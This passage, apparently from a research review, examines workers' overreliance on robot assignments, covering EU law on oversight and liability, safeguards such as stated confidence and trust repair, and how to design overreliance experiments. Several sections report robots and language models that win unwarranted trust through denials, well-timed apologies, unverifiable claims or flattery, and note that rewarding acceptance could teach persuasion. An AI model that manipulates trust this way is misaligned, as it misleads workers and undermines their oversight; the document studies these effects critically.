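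Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and can disregard or override that output. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Those people need not be the ones who receive the instructions. The pump company could appoint a supervisor who watches all the assignments on a screen. Only the supervisor could then override the robot, but would never see the note on the press that the fitter sees. The company could avoid this by giving the fitters authority to override their own assignments, but the Act doesn't clearly require it.

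The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A single odd assignment would rarely qualify, but a series of assignments that cut someone's pay might. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, workers will probably get little use from it before the postponed duties apply in December 2027. The right to an explanation would not oblige the company to change the assignment.

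The Platform Work Directive is more useful to the people it covers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app. They can ask for an explanation of any decision taken or supported by an automated system that significantly affects them, which can include decisions about access to work assignments. They can also ask the platform to review the decision, and it must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

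This is the clearest right in the new laws to question a machine's assignment. It could expose an algorithm that keeps giving someone bad jobs, but it doesn't entitle a courier to wait two weeks before deciding whether to accept a delivery. The directive also protects workers from retaliation when they use their rights, and it forbids automated systems that put undue pressure on platform workers. Both rules address the consequences of refusing an assignment. The fitter would get neither protection, because she works for an ordinary manufacturer, not a digital labour platform.

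The Machinery Regulation does apply to physical robots. Where relevant, manufacturers must make autonomous machines communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what the machines are going to do and why. For example, a robot might have to announce that it is about to cross an aisle. The requirement concerns the machine's own actions, so it probably doesn't require an explanation of why the robot sent the fitter to bench 4.

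Data-protection law may help in more serious cases. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that significantly affect people and that software makes without human involvement. Where a contract or consent allows such decisions, people can demand human intervention and contest the result. A dismissal would very likely be significant enough, but a single assignment usually would not.

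The fitter's strongest protection against an instruction that could injure her immediately is the safety directive of 1989. Under the directive, her employer may not penalise her for leaving her workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, such as a press that is about to fail and throw metal at her. This right would not help much with a loose bearing that might burst a pump months later, although the harm could be just as serious. She would then have to depend on national employment law, a collective agreement or the company's own rules.

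### Who answers for the harm

A robot can't be sued or sign an employment contract, so its assignments are in effect the employer's instructions. The employer must protect workers' safety in every aspect of their work, even when a robot sets the schedule. National laws also generally make employers liable when employees negligently injure others in the course of their work, but they differ on details such as whether an employer can recover some of the compensation from an employee who was seriously at fault.

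In 2021, Aroyo and colleagues called for research on how liability rules should divide the risks of overtrust. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defective products, even if they were not negligent.

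If a loose bearing bursts a pump and injures someone at the customer's plant, that person can claim against the pump's manufacturer. They don't have to prove whether the fitter, the robot or an outdated record caused the defect. The manufacturer may then try to recover its losses from the robot's supplier, which could reply that the manufacturer failed to record the faulty gauge. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a claim for the customer's damaged machinery would have to rely on a contract or other national rules.

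If the press injures the fitter herself, she may be able to claim under her country's system for workplace accidents. She might also have a claim against the manufacturer of the press or the robot, but she would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A robot can send someone to a faulty press because its software is defective or because the employer gave it wrong data. A worker can't normally inspect a robot's records, but the directive allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence.

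Overreliance could affect how much compensation she gets, because a court may reduce a manufacturer's liability if the injured person was partly at fault. The manufacturer might argue that she was careless to run a press with a warning note on it. She could answer that workers predictably follow a robot that is nearly always right, especially when refusing slows them down, and that the manufacturer should have designed for this. Courts have to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective, so evidence of how people follow such robots could support her claim.

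## Safeguards in the robot and in the task

European law requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight, but it doesn't specify which features would keep a fitter from running a faulty press. Researchers have tested several possible safeguards, mostly by measuring how much people trust a robot or how many follow it. These measurements aren't enough to show that a safeguard works, because it should help people refuse bad assignments without making them refuse many good ones.

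### Stated confidence and admitted limits

A robot can show workers how likely each assignment is to be right, but this helps only if its estimates are lower when it is wrong. If the pump robot is right 90% of the time and always shows 90%, the estimate is accurate, but the fitter can't use it to decide which assignments to doubt. A more useful robot might show 98% for 80 assignments in 100 and 58% for the other 20, and be right that often in each group. It would still be right 90% of the time overall. If the fitter followed it on the 80 and relied on the 20 on her own judgement, which is right 75% of the time, she would get 93.4% right.

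Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether a language model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured how often the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best method scored about 0.81 on a mixed set of questions, but every method scored about 0.5 on questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

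Lowering all the model's percentages wouldn't solve this, because the wrong answers still wouldn't stand out. The pump robot could have the same problem. If nothing in its data distinguishes a press with a faulty gauge from one with a working gauge, it will assign the same confidence to the bad assignment as to any other.

The robot could instead state a specific limit, for example that it can detect whether a press runs but not whether its gauge is accurate. The fitter would then know what to check. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing overtrust by revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail, and reducing undertrust by demonstrating what it can do. It also cautions that the way a robot presents its confidence changes how people use the information.

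There is little evidence on whether people act differently when a robot admits its limits. Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, had a small humanoid describe its weaknesses to its partner during a guessing game. The analysis covered only 14 people, measured trust by questionnaire, and reported no separate test of the effect of admitting weaknesses. In Karli and colleagues' kitchen study, nobody used the wrong ingredient when the robot had said it was still learning, but that robot also had a lower rank. A general disclaimer would probably lose its effect if workers heard it before every assignment.

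### Explanations that increase following

A robot's explanation can help a worker find a mistake or persuade her to accept one. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested this in a virtual office evacuation like the one Wagner reported. A robot that had already made mistakes pointed to one exit while a crowd ran to the other, which was equally far away.

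| What the robot displayed | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it | 22% |
| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, because it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| The invitation, because it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The figure for no message comes from an earlier study in the same virtual office, so other differences between the two groups could account for part of the increase. The comparison between the plain invitation and the claim about the closest exit is more reliable because both groups took part in the same experiment. The claim doubled the share who followed the robot (p = 0.018), although the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's. With the empty reason, "because I am a robot", the share was only three points higher than with the plain invitation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

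Following the robot did no harm here, so this was not false acceptance. But people could not check the robot's claim before acting on it, and they would presumably have followed it just as often if its exit had been further away. Wang and colleagues' medication study is another reason for caution, because most people chose the robot's time whether or not it explained its records.

Longer explanations also take time. In a second experiment, Nayyar and colleagues compared a one-sentence reason with a paragraph about the robot's knowledge of the building and its camera. The paragraph did not persuade more people, but it added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. Evacuations in the first experiment took between 30 and 37 seconds on average.

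An explanation is more likely to expose a mistake if it includes a fact that the worker can check, such as the figure of 10 minutes next to worker A's name. If the robot tells the fitter that its record of the press dates from six that morning and doesn't cover the gauge, she has a reason to look at the press, where she will find the note.

### Apologies, promises and denials

After an error, a robot can try to regain trust by apologising, promising to do better, explaining what went wrong or denying fault. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested some of these methods with 319 people in the virtual office. In the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had earlier led them directly to the meeting room, compared with 24% if it had taken a roundabout route and made no attempt to regain their trust.

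An apology or a promise right after the robot's detour did not significantly increase the share of participants who followed it in the emergency. When the robot gave either message during the emergency, while asking people to follow it again, about the same share followed it as followed a robot that had made no detour. The statement "This exit is closer" had the same effect, although the marked exit nearby was about as close. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" may mean little to people who don't know whether there will be a next time.

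The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. A promise during the emergency worked significantly better than one right after the detour (p = 0.003), but the corresponding difference between apologies could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Each of these four groups had only 25 to 34 people, so the experiment may have missed an effect of the early messages. The researchers excluded the 29% of participants who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results describe only people who noticed it.

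Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to address a mistake until it next needs someone's trust. That is good advice for getting people to follow a robot, but not necessarily for preventing overreliance. Right after the error, the worker still has time to ask what caused it, but when the robot gives its next instruction she has to decide quickly, and an apology doesn't help her tell whether the instruction is right.

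Whether she should trust the robot again depends on whether someone has fixed the cause. Suppose the robot is right 90% of the time if its camera is clean and 60% if it isn't, while the fitter is right 75% of the time on her own. The robot tells her that a colleague has cleaned the lens. If q is the probability that this is true, she should follow the robot when

0.90q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.75

which means that q must be above 0.5. A robot that apologises after every error, whether or not anyone has fixed anything, gives her no reason to raise q.

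In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), trust repair restored people's trust in a robot when they would have done better not to trust it. In an online simulation, participants chose 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it themselves. They earned 50 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 if it failed, and earned 30 for steering it. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so letting it work alone earned an average of 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). Participants would therefore have earned the most on average by steering it every time. Letting it work alone would have earned more only if it succeeded more than about 87% of the time.

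After each failure, the robot displayed one of four types of message. From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated how each type affected trust, which their model treats as either high or low:

| Message after a failure | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation, with a remedy | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
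| Denial | 88% | 0% |

Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that long explanations restore trust best and denials preserve it best, though they advise against false denials. But both helped people make the worse choice under the experiment's scoring. One long explanation included a promise that the fault wouldn't happen again, but the success rate stayed at 75%. Some participants may have accepted a lower score to avoid the work of steering.

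The ranking of the messages is also uncertain because it is based on few failures. Even if everyone had always let the robot work alone, there would have been only about 240, or 60 for each type of message. No group saw a failure without a message, so the estimates don't show whether any message was better than none.

People's beliefs about robots may also affect whether an apology works. Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested this in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, using a robot in a virtual warehouse that picked three wrong boxes out of ten. Apologies and denials protected trust better among people who thought the robot could have feelings. This relationship was significantly stronger when the robot apologised than when it stayed silent, but the difference was not significant for denials. Designers could exploit this by making a robot seem more capable of feeling, but Esterwood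 and Robert warn that this may be deceptive and that effective repair can lead people to trust a robot they shouldn't. In their experiment, the robot kept making mistakes at the same rate after apologising or promising to improve.

### Making workers think before they accept

Forced reflection requires people to think before they accept advice. For example, before sending the fitter to bench 4, the pump robot could ask her where she would fit the bearings. She might then remember bench 2, or look at the press and find the note. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, as evidence that interfaces that encourage people to think can reduce overreliance on AI.

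This takes time, but it could easily be worthwhile. If each question takes 15 seconds and a bad batch wastes 300 minutes, as in the earlier example, preventing one bad batch saves as much time as 1,200 questions take. The larger risk is that stating an answer first will make the fitter reluctant to change it, so that she refuses more good assignments. It would therefore make sense to ask only when an error would be serious or the robot is unsure.

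Ibrahim and colleagues suggest smaller obstacles too, such as an extra click or a disclaimer at an important decision. These slow people down but don't necessarily make them think. A worker who has to press "confirm" 100 times a day will probably soon do it without reading.

Breaking a decision into parts is another way to involve people. Xu and colleagues tried this on 122 questions on which a language model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. One group saw the model's two most likely answers before giving their own. For another group, the model split each question into parts, people answered the parts on which it had low confidence, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

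| Type of help | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Suggestions significantly improved accuracy when the model was right but not when it was wrong. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, which they did not find in the group that worked on subtasks.

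That interpretation needs some qualification. Without help, people answered about a fifth of the second set of questions correctly, so many of those who adopted a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway. Overall, the suggestions didn't reduce accuracy on these questions. The 12-point difference between the two improvements is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −2 to +26 points (estimated from the published figures).

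Subtasks are not clearly a better safeguard either. People who worked on them did no better than people without help, even when the model was right. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtask group relied less on the model because the group didn't see its answers, but the interface described in their paper showed the model's proposed answer to each subtask.

Splitting questions into subtasks failed completely when the questions were about suspicious AI assistants. For example, the model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The pump robot could make a similar mistake by asking the fitter whether the bearings have arrived and whether the press is free, but not whether the gauge is accurate.

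### Estimating trust and warning when it is too high

Constant warnings add to people's workload, so a system with adaptive calibration warns them only when their trust seems out of line with its reliability. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this with 116 people who inspected potholes using a simulated drone. The weather could make the drone's automatic inspection more or less reliable. The system monitored when people relied on the drone and prompted them to reconsider if their reliance seemed inappropriate. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports that giving cues selectively in this way improved trust and team performance.

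*CRiDiT* (2026), a system for testing this approach with language models, calculates a simple difference:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine reliability

If the gap is larger than a chosen threshold, the system treats the person as overtrusting it, or as undertrusting it if the gap is in the other direction. In either case, it displays a warning and prompts the language model to respond differently. A lower threshold detects smaller mismatches but produces more warnings.

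To estimate trust, a system can count the robot's successes and failures. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) adds a fixed weight to a number α after each success and another to a number β after each failure. Estimated trust is then α/(α + β). Suppose both numbers start at 2, a success adds 1 to α, and a failure adds 2 to β, because people often react more strongly to failures:

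| What the fitter has seen | α | β | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 good assignments | 11 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Then a bad one | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Then 9 more good ones | 20 | 4 | 0.83 |

If a sensor fault now reduces the robot's accuracy to 0.60, the gap is 0.23. With a threshold of 0.10, the system would warn her.

Under this rule, a failure lowers estimated trust less after a long good record. If the fitter had seen 90 good assignments before the first bad one, her estimated trust would fall by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 11 in the table. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that the model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. But the rule may fit other situations less well. In Ullrich and colleagues' safari experiment,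 three failures after three perfect weeks more than halved people's trust, far more than these weights would predict.

People also form opinions of a robot from what their colleagues tell them. *TIP* (2023) extends the rule to include this, but assumes that co-workers report their trust honestly. A fitter may not report hers honestly if she thinks her supervisor wants to hear good things about the robot.

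The delivery experiment shows how a system can estimate trust from what someone chooses to do. In Mangalindan and colleagues' model, people with high trust always let the robot handle easy deliveries alone, while people with low trust do so 51% of the time. If the system starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a participant's trust is high, and she lets the robot handle an easy delivery alone, the chance rises to:

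0.50 × 1 / (0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.51) = 66%

If the delivery then fails, the next estimate from the table of messages is 58% after a denial (0.66 × 0.88) and 46% after an apology and a promise (0.66 × 0.67 + 0.34 × 0.04). The choice of message therefore affects how much the participant will trust the robot. Mangalindan and colleagues plan to use the model to manage people's trust while they work. A system that aimed for the highest score in this task would have to keep trust low, while one that aimed for the most use of the robot would have to keep it high.

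Adaptive calibration can also make things worse if the robot's estimate of its own reliability is wrong. Suppose its true accuracy has fallen to 60%, but its estimate is still 90% because it doesn't account for the faulty gauge. The fitter has read the note, and her trust has dropped to 70%. The system calculates a gap of −20 points, classifies her trust as too low and encourages her to follow the robot.

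The robot can also mistake compliance under pressure for trust, and a warning about its reliability won't help in that case. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that researchers very rarely measure trust from behaviour in real time, and suggests using cameras, motion sensors and microphones. In a workplace, these sensors would give the employer a record of each worker's doubts, which could make people less willing to show them.

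### Practice, refusal and a second source

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. In the workshop, a trainer could mix ten bad assignments into a practice shift and then show the fitter which ones she accepted. The errors should be plausible, because an assignment to a nonexistent bench would teach her nothing about faulty gauges.

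One session probably wouldn't be enough. In the study by Ullrich and colleagues, the effect of seeing a robot fail had mostly disappeared after a week of good results that participants were asked to imagine. The company could repeat the exercise from time to time, as long as someone stops any planted error before it reaches a customer. If supervisors used the results to punish people, workers might start refusing anything unusual.

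An easy way to refuse helps people who already suspect a mistake. The fitter could press a button marked "machine problem", and the robot could offer her bench 2 without logging the delay against her. It should also adjust everyone else's schedule to fit the change. Easier refusal probably makes people less willing to accept assignments in general, but no better at recognising bad ones. In the earlier example of a robot promoted to supervisor, moving the fitter's c back from −0.5 to 0 would roughly halve her false acceptances but more than double her false rejections.

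A second source of information can improve the fitter's judgement. In Esterwood and Robert's warehouse study, a monitor displayed the correct serial number, so participants could check every box the robot handed them. An independent sensor on the press could do something similar for the fitter, but another robot that reads the same schedule would give her no new information.

Even with a good sensor, a smaller share of warnings are correct as the robot improves. Suppose the sensor flags 80% of bad assignments and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 90% of the robot's assignments are good, the sensor gives 12.5 warnings per 100 assignments, and 64% of them are correct. If 98% are good, only about 25% of the warnings are correct, and workers may start to ignore them.

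The robot could also hand the decision back when its data are stale. Suppose it is right 90% of the time with fresh data, and the condition of a press changes once every 40 hours on average. If any such change makes the assignment wrong, the robot's accuracy after t hours without an update is:

accuracy = 0.90 × e^(−t/40)

This falls below the fitter's 75% after about 7.3 hours, so by the end of an eight-hour shift the robot should ask her to choose if nobody has updated the record since the shift began. But the rule depends on the record's age, so it won't catch a recent record that is wrong.

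Handing a decision back to a person helps only if that person is likely to do better than the robot. Xu and colleagues sent questions to people when the model's confidence was low, but this raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the 122 questions hardest for the model, people were right 35% of the time and the model 38%. Always picking the correct answer when either had it would have given 53%, so people got some questions right that the model got wrong, but the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. The fitter may do better than these participants because she knows the presses, but after months of following the robot's plan, she may know less about what the rest of the workshop is doing.

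### How a robot with a language model should behave

A robot that talks fluently could use every persuasive technique described here, including a well-timed apology or a false claim that its option is best. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that language models express their uncertainty honestly, flatter people less and use fewer cues that make them seem human. They point out that people take plain statements as confident ones, so a robot that doesn't state its uncertainty can mislead them.

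For the pump robot, this would mean separating what it has observed from what it assumes. It should give the age of its data, name a realistic alternative and accept a refusal without pleading or acting hurt. If it apologises, it should tell the worker whether anyone has fixed the fault. When she reports that the gauge is wrong, it should record what she said and ask if anything is unclear, without arguing for its original plan. It shouldn't agree with her just to please her, because she may be wrong.

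Training could encourage overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. If a company rewarded the model whenever workers accepted its assignments, the model might learn to persuade workers instead of improving the schedule. Rewarding it for the quality of the finished work would be safer, although some faults appear only months later.

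### Comparing the safeguards

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) cites a survey which found that methods of calibrating trust, and ways of measuring the results, vary so much that studies are often hard to compare. None of the experiments on safeguards described here measured false acceptance, false rejection and time together for a robot that gives people instructions. Most entries in this table are therefore inferences:

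| Safeguard | False acceptance | False rejection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Falls if the robot is less sure when wrong | Rises if it doubts good assignments | Little |
| Explanation | Falls if the worker can check it, may rise if not | Probably falls | More for long explanations |
| Trust repair | Rises if nobody has fixed the fault | Falls | Little |
| The worker's own answer first | Probably falls | May rise | Some on each job |
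| Adaptive warnings | Fall if the robot knows its reliability | May rise with unnecessary warnings | Little |
| Practice with planted errors | Probably falls | May rise | Training sessions |
| Easy refusal | Falls | Rises | Some for rescheduling |
| Second source | Falls if it is independent | Rises with false alarms | Some for checking |
| Handing the decision back | Falls if the person knows better | Rises if she chooses worse than the robot | Some for deciding |

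A second source combined with an easy way to refuse looks most promising for the press, because the fitter could discover the fault and act on it. Explanations and trust repair are the most likely to backfire, since they can make people follow a robot more without improving its instructions. The right balance also depends on what each error costs. At the costs assumed earlier for the company, preventing one bad batch would justify up to 30 needless refusals.

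## Designing experiments that can detect overreliance

To detect overreliance, researchers need to know which of the robot's instructions are wrong and how well people would do without it. Participants must be free to refuse and have something to lose if they make a mistake. To find out whether the robot itself makes a difference, researchers also need to give the same instructions to some participants through a person and to others through ordinary software. None of the experiments described so far has all of these features.

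### What the experiment must include

To detect overreliance, someone other than the robot has to establish which instructions are good. In the virtual evacuation with a crowd that Nayyar and Wagner describe in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, both exits were equally far from the 480 participants, so the experiment can't show false acceptance (following a bad instruction).

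Many designs don't record what people would have done alone. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, for example, participants had to wait for the robot's answer before giving their own. By contrast, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, and a robot gave its opinion after they had made a first judgement. About two-thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024). The robot's advice was random, so anyone whose own judgement was better than chance would on average have done better to ignore it.

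Asking participants for a first answer can put them on their guard, so researchers can instead give a randomly chosen group no instruction. Suppose 25% of fitters use the faulty press when nobody tells them where to go, and 60% use it when the robot sends them there. The robot's instruction then accounts for the difference of 35 percentage points, although the researchers can't tell which fitters it misled.

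The fitter has a real option to refuse if she can use bench 2 without a penalty, but she may still follow an instruction she doubts. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) tested chatbots that gave good or bad advice on computer security. Some participants followed advice they said they distrusted, yet they gave the chatbot higher trust ratings than participants who had run into an error in its instructions. It is therefore worth asking people afterwards which action they thought was right, as well as how much they trusted the adviser.

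Errors can cost participants money without putting them in danger. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot and bet on whether it would put a bottle in the bin. They lost $2 from their payout each time they bet on the robot and it failed. A similar penalty would give someone in a mock workshop a reason to check the press.

### Weaknesses of common designs

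Participants may follow a dangerous instruction because they trust the experimenter to keep them safe. They are usually right to do so, but their behaviour is then weak evidence of trust in the robot. Wagner points out that people might panic if a sham emergency is realistic, and that the data are doubtful if it is unconvincing. Word that the emergency is fake can also spread quickly on a university campus, so researchers have only a few days to run the experiment.

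Another problem is that a hidden person often controls the robot. This lets researchers test behaviour that they can't yet automate, but the operator may unintentionally hesitate before bad instructions or respond faster to some participants. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (2026) reviewed such systems and found only three studies that discussed delays. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) is more transparent, stating that the experimenter acted as the hidden operator and that the researchers repeated a test after the robot malfunctioned. In a study of overreliance, the operator should also follow a script and, where possible, not know which instructions are wrong.

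Results from short sessions or unsuitable participants can be hard to apply to real workplaces. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), people who weren't clinicians spent seven or eight minutes retrieving items from a robotic hospital cart they believed was autonomous. A session that short may be enough to study how people react to a failure, but it can't show what a nurse does after months of good advice from a robot. Student participants may also lack the knowledge to recognise a bad instruction, and they don't risk losing a job by refusing a good one.

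Participants may also be unfamiliar with robots. *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* cites a survey in which 85% of EU citizens had never used one. An experiment that covers only a participant's first meeting with a robot will therefore often measure the effect of novelty as well as overreliance.

Online videos make it easy to recruit large samples, but watching someone else receive an instruction is different from having to act on it. Even interactive simulations can change how people work. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people protect computer servers with the help of patrol robots. Half worked in real university buildings and half in a virtual copy on a screen. Average trust scores did not differ significantly, but people in the real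 buildings often wanted to see intruders for themselves, while those in the virtual copy based their trust on whether the robots' alerts were accurate.

With 14 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust only if the difference was at least about 1.1 standard deviations. Similar trust scores are therefore weak evidence that the two settings are equivalent. More than one session is also useful because reliance can change over time. In an interview, one participant in the real buildings said they had relied on the robots too much at first and later learned to make decisions without depending only on them.

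### Choosing between physical, virtual and field settings

| Setting | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical staging | People deal with a real robot and real surroundings | Danger must be fake, and each session is costly |
| Virtual reality | Researchers can repeat the same emergency safely | People know that the danger isn't real |
| Field trial | Workers face ordinary pressures over weeks or months | It is hard to control conditions or know which instructions were wrong |

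Virtual reality gives researchers much more control. *SIGVerse*, a paper on a virtual platform for robot experiments, notes that even lighting, sound and bystanders' behaviour are hard to keep the same in a real room. In virtual reality, every participant can hear the alarm at the same moment and see the same exit.

Evidence is mixed on whether people behave realistically in virtual reality. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, found no significant differences in trust or engagement when people met a museum robot in reality, in virtual reality or on a screen. But *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity*, a review, cites one study in which people took more risks crossing a virtual street than a real one, and another in which they accepted similar gaps between cars but waited longer.

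Factory workers have also felt less safe in a virtual setting than in a real one. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) had ten workers stand still while a large automated vehicle drove round them, squeezing a trigger to show how threatened they felt. On the closest route, they held the trigger for an average of 6.4 seconds in virtual reality and 3.8 seconds in reality. Three workers said they felt less safe in the virtual version even though they knew nothing could hit them. The sample is small, but the result shows that knowing a danger is fake doesn't always remove the feeling of threat. It doesn't establish whether people also act as they would in real danger.

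Wagner recommends testing many ideas in simulation and then testing the most promising in a few realistic physical experiments. This saves money, but it could discard good ideas if people behave differently in simulation. In his group's own work, a robot's earlier mistake made many people unwilling to follow it in an on-screen simulation but had no visible effect in a real smoky hallway. It would be safer to check with a small physical experiment that the simulation reproduces the behaviour of interest before using it to choose between designs.

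### The virtual-reality crisis testbed

Researchers at Penn State and UC Merced built a virtual testbed to study why people follow robots into danger. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with a fire and one with an active shooter. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes the shooter version in more detail.

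The participant first meets a physical robot in the laboratory. She then puts on a headset and sees a copy of the room, with the robot in the same place. She walks by sliding her feet in special shoe attachments. The robot takes her to a virtual university building, supposedly to collect her opinion of it, and encourages her to explore freely for two minutes. It tells her that she can leave through any visible exit, then asks her to lead the way out. Without these steps, someone used to computer games might assume that she has to follow the robot.

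In the next building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before gunfire breaks out. In two of the three conditions, a robot, either humanoid or less human-looking, then asks the participant to follow it. It recommends hiding even though there are exits nearby, and finally tries to lead them to a distant exit near the shooter when they have already seen other people escape through closer ones. In the third condition, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off, which gives the researchers a baseline for what people do without its advice.

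The baseline is a major improvement on the hallway experiment, where everyone had a robot to follow. It is especially important for interpreting how many people hide. UC Merced reports that in one of the research group's virtual-reality studies, over half of the participants delayed leaving because the robot had told them to stay. Some might have hidden anyway, so the robot's effect is the difference in how many hide between these participants and a group without its advice.

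Hiding also isn't clearly a mistake. Wagner himself has written that a robot should guide people to shelter in place during a school shooting. A participant who knows this advice may agree with the robot without relying on it. The robot's attempt to lead her towards the shooter is a much better test, as long as she has enough information to know where the shooter is. The design also has no human guide or loudspeaker giving the same directions, so it can't show whether people would follow a person or loudspeaker as readily as the robot.

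Holbrook and colleagues were adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt. The pain gives participants a real reason to avoid mistakes, but fear of it may make the task unlike ordinary work. In an exploratory analysis, they searched many measurements for possible predictors of whether participants would follow the robot. They planned to preregister any promising findings and test them again, which is necessary because some apparent predictors will arise by chance.

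### A rule-breaking robot in a virtual warehouse

*The Effect of Interdependence and Co-presence on Compliance with a Rule-breaking Robot* (Geitung, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, studied a situation closer to the pump workshop. Participants sorted boxes by colour in a virtual warehouse. Some depended on the robot to bring them the boxes, while for others it did an unrelated job beside them. When a box of an ambiguous colour appeared, the robot asked the participant to do something that broke the experiment's rules.

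Geitung found no significant difference between the groups in how often people complied or how long they hesitated. Working closely with a robot could still have an effect that the experiment didn't detect. The thesis mentions possible ceiling effects, where nearly everyone behaves the same way, leaving little room for the groups to differ. For example, if 95% of one group complied, the other group's rate could be at most five percentage points higher.

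The ambiguous boxes are also a problem. Participants' comments suggested that the logic of the task mattered more to them than their relationship with the robot. If the rules don't make clear where an orange-red box belongs, the robot's request may seem like a sensible solution. A clearer test would display the rule, use boxes that plainly belong in one place, and have the robot ask participants to put them in another. Researchers could then test ambiguous boxes separately to see whether uncertainty makes people more willing to comply.

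Geitung also considered the task too short and the instructions ambiguous. The experiment usefully set a robot's instructions against a workplace rule, but it measured only compliance. To measure overreliance, it would also need to show that breaking the rule led to a worse result than following it.

### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose researchers want to know whether people accept 11% of bad instructions from a computer and 22% from a robot. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, using the usual two-sided 5% threshold. If every decision is independent, the number of bad instructions they need in each group is approximately:

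n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.165 × 0.835) + 0.84 × √(0.11 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.78)]² / (0.22 − 0.11)² ≈ 178

The average of the two acceptance rates is 0.165, and the average refusal rate is 0.835. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If only one instruction in ten is bad, each group needs about 1,780 instructions in total. Detecting smaller differences takes far more bad instructions, with about 1,900 needed in each group to distinguish 11% from 14%.

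Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because someone who accepts one bad instruction is more likely to accept another. If each person faces m bad instructions and the correlation between any two of her decisions is ρ, the researchers must multiply the number of decisions by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person receives ten bad instructions and the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Each group then needs about 499 decisions, or 50 people. Giving each person 40 bad instructions reduces this only to 40 people per group. Even with unlimited instructions, each group would need 36 people, because more decisions from the same people add little information about everyone else.

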